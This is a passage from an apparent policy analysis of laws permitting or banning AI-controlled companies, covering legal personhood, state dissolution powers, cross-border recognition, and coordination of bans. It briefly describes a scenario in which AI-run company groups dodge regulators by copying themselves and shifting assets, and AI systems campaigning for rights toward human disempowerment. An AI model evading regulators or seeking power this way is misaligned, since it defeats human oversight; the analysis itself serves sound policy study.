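Most of these limits depend on the state's power to close a company that breaks them. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that this power already gives governments an off-switch for AI-run corporations. The state creates a company and can dissolve it, whereas a human being's basic rights do not depend on state recognition.

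*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, which they wrote with Frédéric Pinard, compares the possible legal categories for AI. An AI system could remain an object, as it is now. The law could create a "fictional" person connected with it, as it does for a business. Or the law could recognise the system itself as a "non-fictional" person, with rights like a human being's. The paper evaluates each category by how coherent it would leave the law, meaning how free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions.

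They conclude that object status is adequate for the AI of 2025. It causes some strain, because courts have to trace an unpredictable system's actions back to a person's choices, but treating the system as a person would cause more. For future systems that closely resemble humans, they tentatively favour non-fictional personhood. If people wanted to marry such systems or free them from servitude, a company would be the wrong legal tool. The company would be separate from the AI, just as an art supply shop is separate from its owner, so the AI itself would remain an object. The state could also withdraw the company's rights, which would defeat the purpose of a right not to be enslaved.

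That last weakness is an advantage for a legislature worried about power. If it regrets allowing AI-controlled companies, it can take away rights it granted for convenience.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think the retreat would be much harder. They argue that giving AI almost any rights, including those of a "machine corporation", would gradually lead towards human disempowerment, because AI systems can campaign for more rights. Alexander, Simon and Pinard's analysis weakens the legal part of this claim, since they argue that a fictional person cannot be upgraded into a non-fictional one. The political part still holds, because a rich company could pay for a campaign to change the law.

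Dissolving AI-controlled companies would also be difficult in practice. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre's paper in which one group controls thousands of machine corporations. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. If a court takes six months to dissolve a company and the software can replace it in a day, the regulators will never catch up.

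Courts could respond by treating the group as one defendant and freezing its assets together. American bankruptcy judges already sometimes pool the assets of closely connected companies. A legislature could also limit how many companies one AI-controlled company may form. An order dissolving a company would need to cover whoever supplies its computing power, because dissolution does not switch off the software. Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it, but according to Markovic they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human.

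### The cost of each mistake

A legislature may ban a harmless kind of company or permit a harmful one. AI Frontiers argues that laws against AI personhood are premature because nobody yet knows which rights and duties for AI would benefit society, and because laws are hard to repeal. It argues that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but it favors narrow limits and small real-world trials over a broad ban, since legal status might strengthen human control over AI.

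The argument is persuasive against closing the question forever, but it is a weaker reason to permit AI-controlled companies, because permission can also be hard to undo. Few people have a stake in keeping a ban on a kind of company that hardly exists, and a legislature can repeal the ban with one vote. Permission creates owners, employees and compliance firms with a reason to oppose repeal, and tax revenue that governments have a reason to protect.

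A simple calculation with invented figures shows when a state gains by waiting. Suppose AI-controlled companies have a 10% chance of being harmful. They would be worth $100 million a year to the state if harmless and cost it $500 million a year if harmful. The state plans for 20 years, and two years of experience would reveal whether the companies are harmful. The calculation gives future money the same weight as present money.

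| Decision | Average value over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Ban permanently | $0 |
| Permit permanently | $800 million |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then permit | $720 million |
| Wait two years, learn from trials elsewhere, permit if harmless | $1,620 million |
| Run a two-year trial and end it if harmful | $1,700 million |
| Run the same trial, but fail to end a harmful form half the time | $1,250 million |

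Waiting is valuable here only if the state learns something in the meantime. If other places are running trials, the state can learn from them and lose only two years of benefits. Running its own trial is slightly better if the state can reliably end a form of company that proves harmful. If the chance of failing to do so exceeds about 9%, waiting to learn from others is better.

If the possible harm were $5 billion a year, permanent permission would carry a large expected loss, and the two-year trial would be worth $800 million, about half as much as waiting for evidence from elsewhere. Making the trial one-hundredth the size would bring its value back to roughly $1,612 million, provided the state learned as much from it.

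A small trial might not show whether AI-controlled companies would gain political power, because that power appears only when companies are large or numerous. A trial can reveal whether they cheat suppliers or injure customers, because those problems appear in small businesses too. But legislators would learn almost nothing from ten well-behaved snack companies about what ten thousand rich ones would do, so a good result from a programme like Delaware's would not justify removing the limits on size and political spending.

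### What an expiry date can undo

A law is easier to end if it expires automatically, because its supporters then need votes to renew it, rather than its opponents needing votes to repeal it. Delaware's draft has an expiry date. But renewal can become routine. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 was for 21 years, but the Dutch government kept extending it until the end of 1799, by which time the company was ruined. The state then took over its possessions, and Indonesians had to fight for their independence a century and a half later. Similarly, the US Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it many times and made it permanent in 2015.

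Expiry also leaves existing commitments to settle. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that a corporate charter was a contract that a state could not simply rewrite. States have since reserved the right to change their company laws, and an expiry date written into the law from the start gives founders the same warning. Contracts with outsiders would still have to be resolved. Suppose Lobby Snacks has twelve employees and three years left on a warehouse lease when the law expires. If the state dissolves the company, its assets go first to creditors, the landlord may have a claim for lost rent, and the employees lose their jobs, so they will probably ask their representatives to extend the law well before it expires.

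A better exit would be to convert Lobby Snacks into an ordinary LLC with a person in charge. The lease and the jobs could continue, and the only change would be that the software no longer ran the company. Legislators could reduce the disruption further by forbidding contracts that run far beyond the expiry date.

An expiry date cannot undo an election the company helped to decide or a law it helped to pass, so limits on political spending would have to apply from the first day. If the company had no owner, whatever remained after creditors were paid might go wherever the founder's operating agreement directed, including to another ownerless company, unless the statute sent it to the state or to a charity run by people. An ownerless company also has nobody ready to take over from the software. Ana could run the vending machines herself the next morning, but if she had left years earlier,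 the state would have to find a new manager or shut the business down.

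## What happens when an AI-run company operates across borders

A country can dissolve only companies formed under its own law, so a country that bans AI-controlled companies also has to decide how to treat foreign ones that operate there.

Suppose Argentina passes its bill and Ana forms Lobby Snacks in Buenos Aires as an automated company. She wants to put 40 vending machines in offices in Frankfurt. Suppose also that Germany has banned AI-controlled companies. The ban is imaginary, but German courts have decided many disputes over foreign companies, so the likely results are easier to predict.

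### Whether Lobby Snacks exists in Germany

To decide whether a foreign business is a company, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States apply the law of the place where it was formed. If Argentine law makes Lobby Snacks a company, they recognize it as one too, and Argentine law continues to govern its internal affairs. Other countries follow the real-seat doctrine, which applies the law of the place from which people run the company. Under this doctrine, a company run from Germany must meet Germany's requirements for forming a company, wherever the founder filed the papers.

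German courts still apply the real-seat doctrine to companies from most countries outside the EU. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company with its real seat in Germany as a partnership. The company could still sue, but its members lost limited liability. If Lobby Snacks had its real seat in Frankfurt, a court would probably treat Ana, its only owner, as a sole trader, personally liable for its debts. An injured customer would be better off than if Germany had recognised the company. But if Ana had already left, there would be no owner to hold liable, and the customer might have nothing to claim against except the machines.

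When software runs a company, its real seat is hard to locate. German courts look for the place where management's basic decisions turn into daily business, but Ana lives in Buenos Aires, the software runs in a data centre in Virginia, and the machines are in Frankfurt. Centuro Global's *Argentina wants AI to run companies* (2026) raises the same problem for tax. Most countries treat a company as resident where people manage it, so a company without human managers might be resident nowhere. Countries can usually still tax a foreign company's fixed place of business, and the OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty discusses whether vending machines count as one. A legislature could define the real seat by statute, for example as the place where the company makes most of its sales.

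If Lobby Snacks has its real seat in Buenos Aires, Germany has no reason under the doctrine to refuse to recognize it, since both approaches lead to Argentine law. German courts can reject a foreign rule whose result clearly conflicts with basic principles of German law, but recognizing a vending company that pays its bills is not an obvious conflict. The ban would therefore need to state that it covers companies formed abroad.

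Argentina could not easily object to such a rule, because its own 1972 companies law treats a foreign company as local, for the purposes of formation and supervision, if the company has its seat or main business in Argentina.

### Selling, buying and banking

Germany can easily stop the Frankfurt machines. German law requires vending machine operators to display their name and address on each machine. Officials may also stop a business started by a foreign legal person whose legal capacity Germany does not recognise. But they would still have to know that software runs Lobby Snacks. A foreign register that labels AI-controlled companies would help, as would a rule like Delaware's that requires the company's name to include "AIC". One country's integration law can therefore make another country's ban easier to enforce.

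Suppose Lobby Snacks orders €20,000 of lemonade from a bottler in Munich, and the contract does not specify which country's law governs it. Under EU rules, a sale of goods normally follows the law of the seller's home country, so German law applies. A clause choosing Argentine law would not avoid the ban in a German court, because the same rules let a court apply its own country's most important prohibitions whatever the parties agreed.

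German law normally makes a contract void if it violates a statutory prohibition. That could hurt the bottler, which has delivered the lemonade and would have to claim back its value instead of suing for the agreed price. A better ban would let outsiders enforce their contracts with the company but not let the company enforce them.

A Frankfurt bank could refuse Lobby Snacks an account after its usual checks on beneficial owners. But Lobby Snacks could keep its money in Buenos Aires and take card payments through a firm licensed in Ireland. EU law allows a payment firm licensed in one member state to serve customers in the others, and leaves most of the supervision to the firm's home country. Germany could forbid the firm from processing payments from the Frankfurt machines, but it might need Irish officials to enforce the order.

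### Collecting a judgment

Suppose a machine falls on a German customer, who sues Lobby Snacks in Frankfurt and wins €500,000. The court can hear the case because the injury happened there, and under EU rules German law normally governs liability. Officials can seize the 40 machines, which might sell for €3,000 each, for a total of €120,000. To collect the other €380,000, the customer would have to ask an Argentine court to enforce the judgment. Argentine courts do this if the foreign judgment meets conditions such as proper notice to the defendant.

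They would be much less likely to collect a German fine for breaking the ban, because countries generally don't enforce one another's penalties without an agreement to do so. A fine of €1 million might therefore cost Lobby Snacks no more than the machines, cash and stock it keeps in Germany.

### When the company comes from another EU country

Germany would have much less freedom if Ana had formed Lobby Snacks in another EU country. Suppose Estonia created a legal form for AI-controlled companies and she used it. Freedom of establishment under EU law gives companies formed in one member state the right to do business in another. Three judgments of the European Court of Justice limit how far the host country can restrict that right.

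In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a company in Britain, which required almost no starting capital, and used it to do business only in Denmark. Denmark refused to register a branch because the couple were avoiding its minimum capital of 200,000 kroner. The European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse, because choosing the country with the least restrictive company law was not in itself an abuse. Denmark could still act against fraud.

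In *Überseering BV v Nordic Construction Company Baumanagement GmbH (NCC)* (2002), a Dutch company sued over defective building work on its property in Düsseldorf. Two Germans had bought all its shares, and the German courts concluded that its real seat had moved to Germany. They refused to let it sue because it had not reincorporated under German law. The European Court of Justice held that Germany had to recognise the company's capacity to sue. Member states had drawn up a convention on recognising one another's companies in 1968, but it never took effect (Roth 2003, *From Centros to Ueberseering*). The Court decided that companies could rely on freedom of establishment without it.

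*Inspire Art* (2003) concerned a British company that sold art in Amsterdam. Dutch law required such companies to describe themselves as "formally foreign" and to meet Dutch capital requirements, and it made directors personally liable if the company did not comply. The Court rejected these rules. According to ECGI's *Centros and European Company Law*, the three judgments together prevent a host country from refusing to register a branch, denying a company's legal personality, or imposing special disclosure and liability rules on it.

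Gelter (2015) concludes in *Centros, the Freedom of Establishment for Companies* that member states can no longer effectively apply the real-seat doctrine to one another's companies, and that founders can in principle choose the best legal form from any member state. Estonia's decision to allow AI-controlled companies could therefore open the German market to them. Germany could not simply refuse to recognize the Estonian Lobby Snacks as a company. It would also have trouble requiring only foreign companies to add "AI-controlled" to their names, since that resembles the Dutch label. Requiring every business to tell customers when software is in charge would be easier to defend.

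### Whether public policy could justify a refusal

The EU treaties allow member states to restrict freedom of establishment on grounds of public policy, public security or public health. The Court also accepts some restrictions that protect other general interests, as long as they do not discriminate and go no further than necessary. In *Überseering*, it recognised that protecting creditors, employees and tax authorities might justify some restrictions, but not denying a company the capacity to sue altogether.

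Germany's best precedent is probably *Omega* (2004). Bonn had banned a laser game because players pretended to kill people. The operator used equipment from a British firm, and Britain allowed the game. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban because it protected human dignity, a fundamental value in German law. Germany did not have to show that other member states shared its view.

By analogy, Germany could argue that software should not have the final say over people's jobs or livelihoods. That argument would be stronger against a company that hires and dismisses staff than against one that only restocks lemonade. Germany would find it harder to justify a ban on the ground that victims may go unpaid, because compulsory insurance would address that problem while restricting business less.

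Whether Germany's rule survived in court would also depend on its form. Germany could require a human to approve certain decisions in every business operating there, including German ones. This would leave the Estonian company's legal status alone and restrict only what it does in Germany, as the Bonn ban did. Such a rule would have a reasonable chance of surviving, whereas a refusal to recognise the company would probably fail. The Court has not ruled on either approach in a case about AI control. Germany's position would be weaker if it let software run German companies in practice but not foreign ones.

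Argentina and Delaware are outside the EU, so companies formed there cannot rely on freedom of establishment. But a 1954 treaty protects Delaware companies in Germany by requiring Germany and the United States to recognise each other's companies, and German courts generally apply the law of the place where an American company was formed. A German ban that denied the legal status of a Delaware AIC could breach that treaty.

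An Argentine company could also form a subsidiary in an EU member state. A properly formed Dutch subsidiary could use freedom of establishment even though its owner was Argentine. This would not require the Netherlands to have a special form for AI-controlled companies if the subsidiary had a human director who carried out the software's decisions.

### Whether Utah or Idaho could refuse a Delaware AIC

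Within the United States, the internal affairs rule has much the same effect as the *Centros* line of cases in Europe. Under this rule, the law of the state where a company was formed governs who may manage it, what managers owe the owners and how owners vote. This is meant to protect companies from conflicting requirements about their organisation. The rule does not cover dealings with outsiders, so Utah's safety, employment and consumer laws would apply to machines in Salt Lake City.

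Quinn reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, have registered in Delaware. A state that stopped respecting Delaware's company law in general would disrupt a large part of its own economy, while refusing to recognize only AI-controlled companies would disrupt it much less.

If Delaware passes its draft and Lobby Snacks becomes an AIC, Idaho's exclusion law would hardly affect the company. That law restricts only the granting of personhood, and Delaware would have granted the company's status.

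The wording enacted by the Utah Legislature (2024) is more of a problem because it also forbids courts to "recognize legal personhood in" AI. Two provisions in the Delaware draft could help an opponent invoke this ban. One includes an AI agent in the definition of "person" when the word refers to a manager, and the other makes the operating agreement binding on the agent as well as the company and its owner. Since Utah's definition of personhood covers obligations, the opponent could argue that a Utah court would break the law by treating the agent as bound.

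A judge could avoid this by treating the software as the means through which Lobby Snacks acts, so that only the company has rights and duties. Utah's current law is not clear enough to support refusing the whole company, so legislators who wanted that result would have to pass a clearer one.

The US Constitution would limit even a clearer law, because it requires states to give "full faith and credit" to one another's laws and court judgments. The Supreme Court gives states some room to prefer their own policy over another state's law, but it allows no general public policy exception for judgments. If Lobby Snacks won $50,000 from a Utah distributor in a Delaware court that had jurisdiction, Utah would have to enforce the judgment even if it disapproved of a company managed by software.

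### Licensing a company from another state

States have more control when an out-of-state company operates locally. They normally require it to register, and until it does, it usually cannot sue in the state's courts. Its contracts generally remain valid, and it can still defend itself if sued. A company operating vending machines in Salt Lake City would probably have to register, whereas one taking orders online from Delaware often would not.

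Idaho and Utah have each adopted a version of the model LLC statute. Under the model, a state may not reject a foreign LLC just because its home law is different, but the LLC gets no powers there that a local LLC lacks. Utah might rely on the second rule to stop Lobby Snacks from using an AI manager there. But an AIC is a new kind of entity, so officials would first have to decide whether rules written for LLCs cover it.

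In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court held that corporations do not have citizens' constitutional right to equal treatment in other states. That left states broad power to exclude out-of-state corporations or set conditions for admitting them. Later cases narrowed this power where interstate trade is involved. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), a Tennessee merchant sued a Mississippi farmer who had not delivered his cotton. Mississippi's courts dismissed the case because the merchant had not registered there. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the purchase was part of interstate commerce.

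Utah would therefore take less legal risk by refusing a licence for machines in local offices than by closing its courts to an AIC that ships snacks into the state. It would also have to treat local companies the same way, because a law that stopped Delaware's AICs but allowed AI managers in Utah's own companies would look like protectionism.

A general rule on what companies may sell in Utah could have a wider effect. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even when the pigs are raised elsewhere. Utah might likewise ban sales by AI-controlled companies on moral grounds. But courts might treat that ban less favourably, because California regulated a product, while banning a type of seller would come closer to regulating how another state organises its companies.

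Congress could override both Delaware and Utah, so a federal ban would bind Delaware even though a Utah ban could not. TechSpot reports that Comer, the House committee chairman investigating the Delaware draft, warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

### Delaware's claim to govern disputes

The Delaware General Assembly's draft is meant to keep disputes about AICs under Delaware's law and in its courts. Section 81-104 applies Delaware law to an AIC's internal affairs and to its owner's liability for the company's debts. This largely follows the usual American rule, and other states would probably accept it for a company whose status they recognised.

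The same section goes further on contracts, applying Delaware law to everything connected with any contract an AIC makes unless the contract provides otherwise. If Lobby Snacks bought lemonade from the Munich bottler under a contract that did not mention governing law, a Delaware court would apply Delaware law, but a German court would apply German law under its own rule, which the draft cannot change. For injuries, the draft applies Delaware law only where the ordinary principles for choosing between countries' laws allow it. Those principles usually lead to the law of the place where the harm occurred.

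Section 8008 requires an AIC to disclose, before dealing with another company, that any dispute over the transaction belongs exclusively in Delaware's Court of Chancery. If the other company goes ahead after receiving the notice, the draft treats it as having consented. Section 81-104 lets the parties choose a different governing law, but Section 8008 has no similar exception for choosing a different court.

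American courts often enforce an agreement about where to sue, even one in standard terms that nobody negotiated. A Utah court might therefore honour the notice if the supplier clearly received it before accepting the order. A Delaware statute that calls the Court of Chancery exclusive would be a weaker reason to do so. In *Tennessee Coal, Iron & Railroad Co. v. George* (1914), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not stop a Georgia court from hearing an injured worker's claim by reserving such claims for Alabama's courts. An office worker hurt by a machine would be in an even stronger position than the supplier, because she never transacted with the AIC and Section 8008 does not deem her to have consented to anything.

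A German court would probably ask whether the Munich bottler had agreed to sue in Delaware. A signed contract with a clause choosing Delaware's courts would be good evidence. An emailed notice from the software, followed by a delivery of lemonade, would be much weaker evidence. An international convention on choice-of-court agreements binds EU countries, but it does not require Germany to send the case to Delaware because the United States has signed it without ratifying it.

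Suppose Lobby Snacks sued the bottler in Delaware anyway and won because the bottler did not appear. To collect in Munich, Lobby Snacks would need a German court to recognise the judgment. That court would check whether Delaware had jurisdiction by German standards, and deemed consent might not be enough.

The draft's jurisdiction clauses are more useful to a foreign creditor who is willing to sue in Delaware. If the creditor cannot serve an AIC's registered agent there, the Secretary of State can accept the court papers instead. The owner also consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts and remains bound after giving up ownership. The bottler could therefore sue both Lobby Snacks and Snack Holdings in Delaware without having to find either.

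It is less clear whether a sandbox AIC could trade in Germany. The draft says the programme gives companies limited access to the market in Delaware. It lets the committee make agreements with foreign regulators, which may include letting participants operate elsewhere, but it doesn't specify whether a company needs such an agreement before selling abroad. The committee couldn't exempt Lobby Snacks from German or Utah law, because its exemptions cover only Delaware's rules. Participants must obey "all laws" from which they have no exemption, and a court would have to decide whether that includes a foreign ban.

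### What a one-country ban can reach

Germany's power depends largely on how Lobby Snacks reaches its customers. Assume again that it is an Argentine company.

| Business | What Germany can do alone | What would be hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vending machines in Frankfurt offices | Remove the machines and close the German bank account | Little, once officials know software runs the company |
| Snacks sold through a German wholesaler | Forbid the wholesaler to buy from Lobby Snacks | Purchases through a middleman that hides where the goods came from |
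| Designs sold online and paid for by card | Order German banks to block payments | Payments through foreign accounts |
| Designs sold online for Bitcoin | Block the website and fine German businesses that buy | Sales to individuals who use another route to the site |
| A German company that follows the software's instructions | Enforce the ban directly | Finding out who makes the decisions |

Governments have used payment rules against foreign online businesses before. In 2006 the US Congress required banks and card networks to take steps to block payments to illegal gambling sites, many of them abroad. A similar rule could make it harder for an AI-controlled company to sell to ordinary German customers, most of whom pay through banks. It would work less well against a company whose customers were other software programs paying in Bitcoin.

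Germany could also forbid its residents to own or set up AI-controlled companies anywhere in the world. Residents already have to report large shareholdings in foreign companies to the tax authorities, so officials would have some information to help enforce the ban. The ban would not affect Ana while she lived in Argentina, and its ownership rule could not apply to a company that has no owner.

The German company in the last row is the easiest way around the ban if Ana is willing to deceive officials. Germany requires the managing director of an ordinary private company to be human. Ana could appoint a nominee in Frankfurt, have the company buy its own machines, and let software in Buenos Aires choose the stock and prices. German officials would see a local company with a human director, and no rule on recognising foreign companies would apply.

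## What it costs countries to coordinate a ban or a common legal form

A country acting alone can remove an AI-controlled company's vending machines, but it has much less power over a company that sells online from abroad. It needs other countries' help to reach that company. The coordination cost is what the countries spend on negotiating a common rule, monitoring who breaks it and enforcing it. It may also include payments to holdouts, the countries that stay outside the rule and profit from doing so.

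The usual argument is that a ban needs almost every country to join, while integration can start with one. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez rely on the claim about bans when they predict that businesses banned in the United States would move offshore. That depends on whether another country could make money by hosting them.

### When hosting stops paying

Suppose one country lets AI-controlled companies form there and sell to the whole world. In this invented example, the country earns $5 billion from fees and taxes and spends $1 billion running the system, while its companies cause $8 billion of harm in other countries. The host gains $4 billion, but the world as a whole loses $4 billion.

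Suppose countries that account for a share *m* of world demand refuse to deal with these companies. The host then earns 5(1 − *m*) and still spends 1. If *m* is 0.5, it earns 2.5 and keeps 1.5. At *m* = 0.8 it earns only the 1 it spends, so hosting loses money above that share. A ban can therefore succeed without every country, as long as it includes countries with more than four-fifths of world demand.

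That is still a very large coalition. The United States, the European Union and China together make up about 60% of world GDP, which is only a rough guide to demand. The United States alone makes up about a quarter, so the rest of the world could not reach 80% without it.

The threshold rises if hosting earns more or if enforcement is incomplete. Some customers in countries with a ban will buy through middlemen or pay in Bitcoin. The table shows how much of world demand the countries with a ban must account for before hosting is no longer profitable, assuming hosting still costs the host 1.

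| Host's earnings if nobody refuses | No leaks | 10% of refused trade gets through | 20% gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% | Impossible |
| 20 | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

If earnings are 5 and leaks exceed 20%, a country profits from hosting AI-controlled companies even if every other country joins the ban. Supporters of a ban might then achieve more by closing leaks than by recruiting the last few countries.

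The model leaves out why a country would refuse, which depends on where the harm falls. A country with a tenth of world demand might have to spend 0.2 on enforcement. If the harm falls on customers, as with contaminated drinks, the country suffers 0.8 of the total and can avoid all of it by refusing, so it has a good reason to act alone and needs no treaty.

Refusing works much less well if the harm crosses borders whatever customers do, as with hacking or money laundering. The country's refusal shrinks the business by a tenth, which cuts worldwide harm by 0.8, but the country gets only a tenth of that benefit, or 0.08. Giving up 0.2 to avoid 0.08 of harm makes no sense unless other countries refuse too. A treaty is most useful for this second kind of harm, which is also the kind that worries Harari.

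### Taking the profit out of staying outside

The global minimum tax is a precedent for removing the advantage a country gains by staying out of an agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a tax haven charges 9%, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect the other 6%. If that country does not, other countries where the group operates can. The low rate no longer saves the company anything, so the haven might as well charge 15% and collect the extra 6% itself.

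*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in revenue from the global minimum tax. Guernsey's treasury lead told the newspaper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. John Vella of Oxford University's Centre for Business Taxation said that the longer-term effects would become clear only over the next few years. The tax scholar Andrew Leahey argues that the better test is whether multinationals pay more tax overall, which the havens' revenue does not show.

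Countries could copy this method for insurance. Suppose Argentina requires no insurance, while Germany makes every AI-controlled company that sells there, including German ones, buy a policy costing $50,000 a year. Ana might form Lobby Snacks in Buenos Aires to avoid the premium, but she would have to pay it anyway to sell lemonade in Frankfurt. Argentina would gain little from its lower standard and might decide to require the insurance itself.

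The method would only partly work for AI-controlled companies. Another country can collect tax that the host did not charge, but it cannot carry out a safety test that the host failed to require. The tax also applies to large groups with audited accounts, whereas AI-controlled companies could be tiny and numerous.

### What the United States received

The minimum tax also shows that a powerful holdout can demand an exemption. A draft of President Trump's 2025 tax bill included a "revenge tax" aimed at countries that taxed American companies in ways the administration considered unfair. According to Transport Topics, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent persuaded Republicans in Congress to remove it, and in exchange the other members of the Group of Seven agreed that June to exempt American companies from the minimum tax.

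The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a version of this deal on 5 January 2026, as the OECD announced in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, groups with American parent companies are exempt from both rules that let other countries collect missing tax, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). A Treasury statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout* justifies the exemption on the grounds that American companies remain subject to American minimum taxes.

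Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* points out that the exemption leaves domestic top-up taxes in place, so Ireland can still tax an American group's Irish profits at 15%. The package also includes a later review of whether competition remains fair.

This exemption was a concession to a holdout. If a treaty on AI-controlled companies went the same way, the United States might accept a ban for everyone else on condition that other countries recognised Delaware's AICs. That would leave a quarter of world demand and one of the most popular places to form a company outside the ban.

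Cash payments have a different weakness. In the model, other countries could pay the host slightly more than 4 to stop, which is worth paying to prevent harm of 8. But a second country could then take over the business and ask for 4 as well. By the third payment, the paying countries would have spent more than the harm would have cost them. Some countries might announce plans to host AI-controlled companies just to collect the money.

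### Pressure through banks

Countries can also make it expensive to host AI-controlled companies. FATF, which sets international rules against money laundering, has a network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers (FATF, 2026). It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their defences against money laundering.

FATF's grey list carries no formal penalty. FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to the listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers (*grey list*, 2026). Banks respond anyway, because their own regulators expect them to. On 30 October 2026, for example, the US Treasury's financial crime agency told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

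Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, measured the effect of being listed by FATF in two ways. First, they compared the money flowing into listed countries with the level predicted by a large set of economic and financial conditions, and found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Second, they looked for a sudden change on the day FATF published its decision and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

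Among earlier studies, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) also found a large fall in inflows, but a 2009 study of 38 tax havens found little effect. Lagarda and Verastegui suspect that studies using yearly figures missed a reaction that happens within weeks. They also stress that their results concern flows of money and do not show that grey-listing reduces crime.

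For a small host, these losses could outweigh the income from AI-controlled companies. Grey-listing would cut inflows to a country with a GDP of $40 billion a year by $130 million to $260 million a quarter. If the country hosted 50,000 companies and charged each the $1,000 annual tax in Delaware's draft, it would collect $50 million a year. Inflows are not income, since the country has to repay loans and investors expect a return, but a loss of this size would still concern its government.

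A penalty also reduces the number of countries a ban needs. If listing reduced the host country's payoff in the model by 2, hosting would stop being worthwhile once countries with 40% of world demand refused, instead of 80%. A coalition could reach 40% without the United States.

FATF already asks for some of the relevant information. In its June 2026 statement, it told Bolivia, Kenya, Kuwait and Lebanon, among others, to improve or enforce their rules on company ownership. It could also ask whether a human controls each company, though under its present method a nominee might count. Monaco joined FATF's grey list in June 2024 and strengthened its penalties for breaking ownership rules. It left on 30 October 2026, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*. Such pressure achieves little when a government lacks the means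 to respond. Haiti has been on the list since 2021, and by June 2026 all its deadlines had passed with work still to do.

The threat of listing may also achieve little against a rich country. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, so the threat would worry Argentina more than the United States. It would barely affect a company that keeps its money in Bitcoin.

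### A ban that moved the business abroad

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's prediction. Miners earn new coins by running computers that maintain Bitcoin's records. China had more mining than any other country when it imposed the ban, citing financial stability and energy use.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that after the crackdown, China's reported share of the world's mining power fell to practically zero in July and August 2021. Worldwide mining power reached its lowest point on 27 June and had almost fully recovered by 21 December, as miners moved abroad. By August the United States had 35% of the total and Kazakhstan 18%. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, found that China's share was already falling sharply before the crackdown.

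In September 2021, China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero back to 22%. Nobody could have built so many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had never stopped and had spent the summer disguising their location with foreign internet connections. The reported zero was therefore partly the result of concealment, and official figures could be misleading in the same way about a ban on AI-controlled companies.

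Bitcoin mining in China has continued despite the 2021 ban. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* put China's share of global mining at 14% in October 2025 and quoted another estimate of 15% to 20%. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* equates the 14% to about 145 exahashes per second of computing power. That is three-quarters of the world's total in December 2021, although newer machines account for much of the growth. ForkLog reported a share of 12% in April 2026. Cheap electricity seems to be the main reason mining has continued, and some local governments had built more data centres than they could fill.

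Unlike most businesses, Bitcoin mining has no customers who could refuse to buy. The network pays whoever does the work, wherever they are, so a host country keeps all its mining earnings however many other countries disapprove. An AI-controlled company that sells designs online for Bitcoin is in a similar position, though it still has to find buyers. Lobby Snacks, by contrast, has to put its machines where its customers are.

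AI-controlled companies are harder to detect than cryptocurrency mines. China failed to find many mines, even though a mine needs thousands of machines and a great deal of power. Software that runs a small company needs only a rented account in a data centre that serves thousands of other customers.

Host countries can also change their minds. After power cuts in late 2021, Kazakhstan raised taxes on miners and began pursuing unregistered ones, and its share of world mining fell to 13% by January 2022. A country that welcomed AI-controlled companies might likewise become less enthusiastic after a few large frauds against its own residents. In the model, if the cost of hosting rose from 1 to 2, countries with 60% of world demand would have to refuse, down from 80%.

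### Agreeing on the narrow rule first

Negotiation can fail even when almost everyone wants a ban. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against cloning human babies, a practice hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to cover cloning embryos for medical research as well. Britain and several other countries, which allowed that research, refused. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

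In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration calling on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. British researchers continued their work under British law.

Negotiators on AI-controlled companies could make the same mistake. Many governments might agree to forbid ownerless companies, since few people have asked for such companies. Far fewer would forbid software from managing a company that a person owns, because investment funds and online shops already come close to that. If negotiators insisted on putting both bans in one treaty, they could fail to get either.

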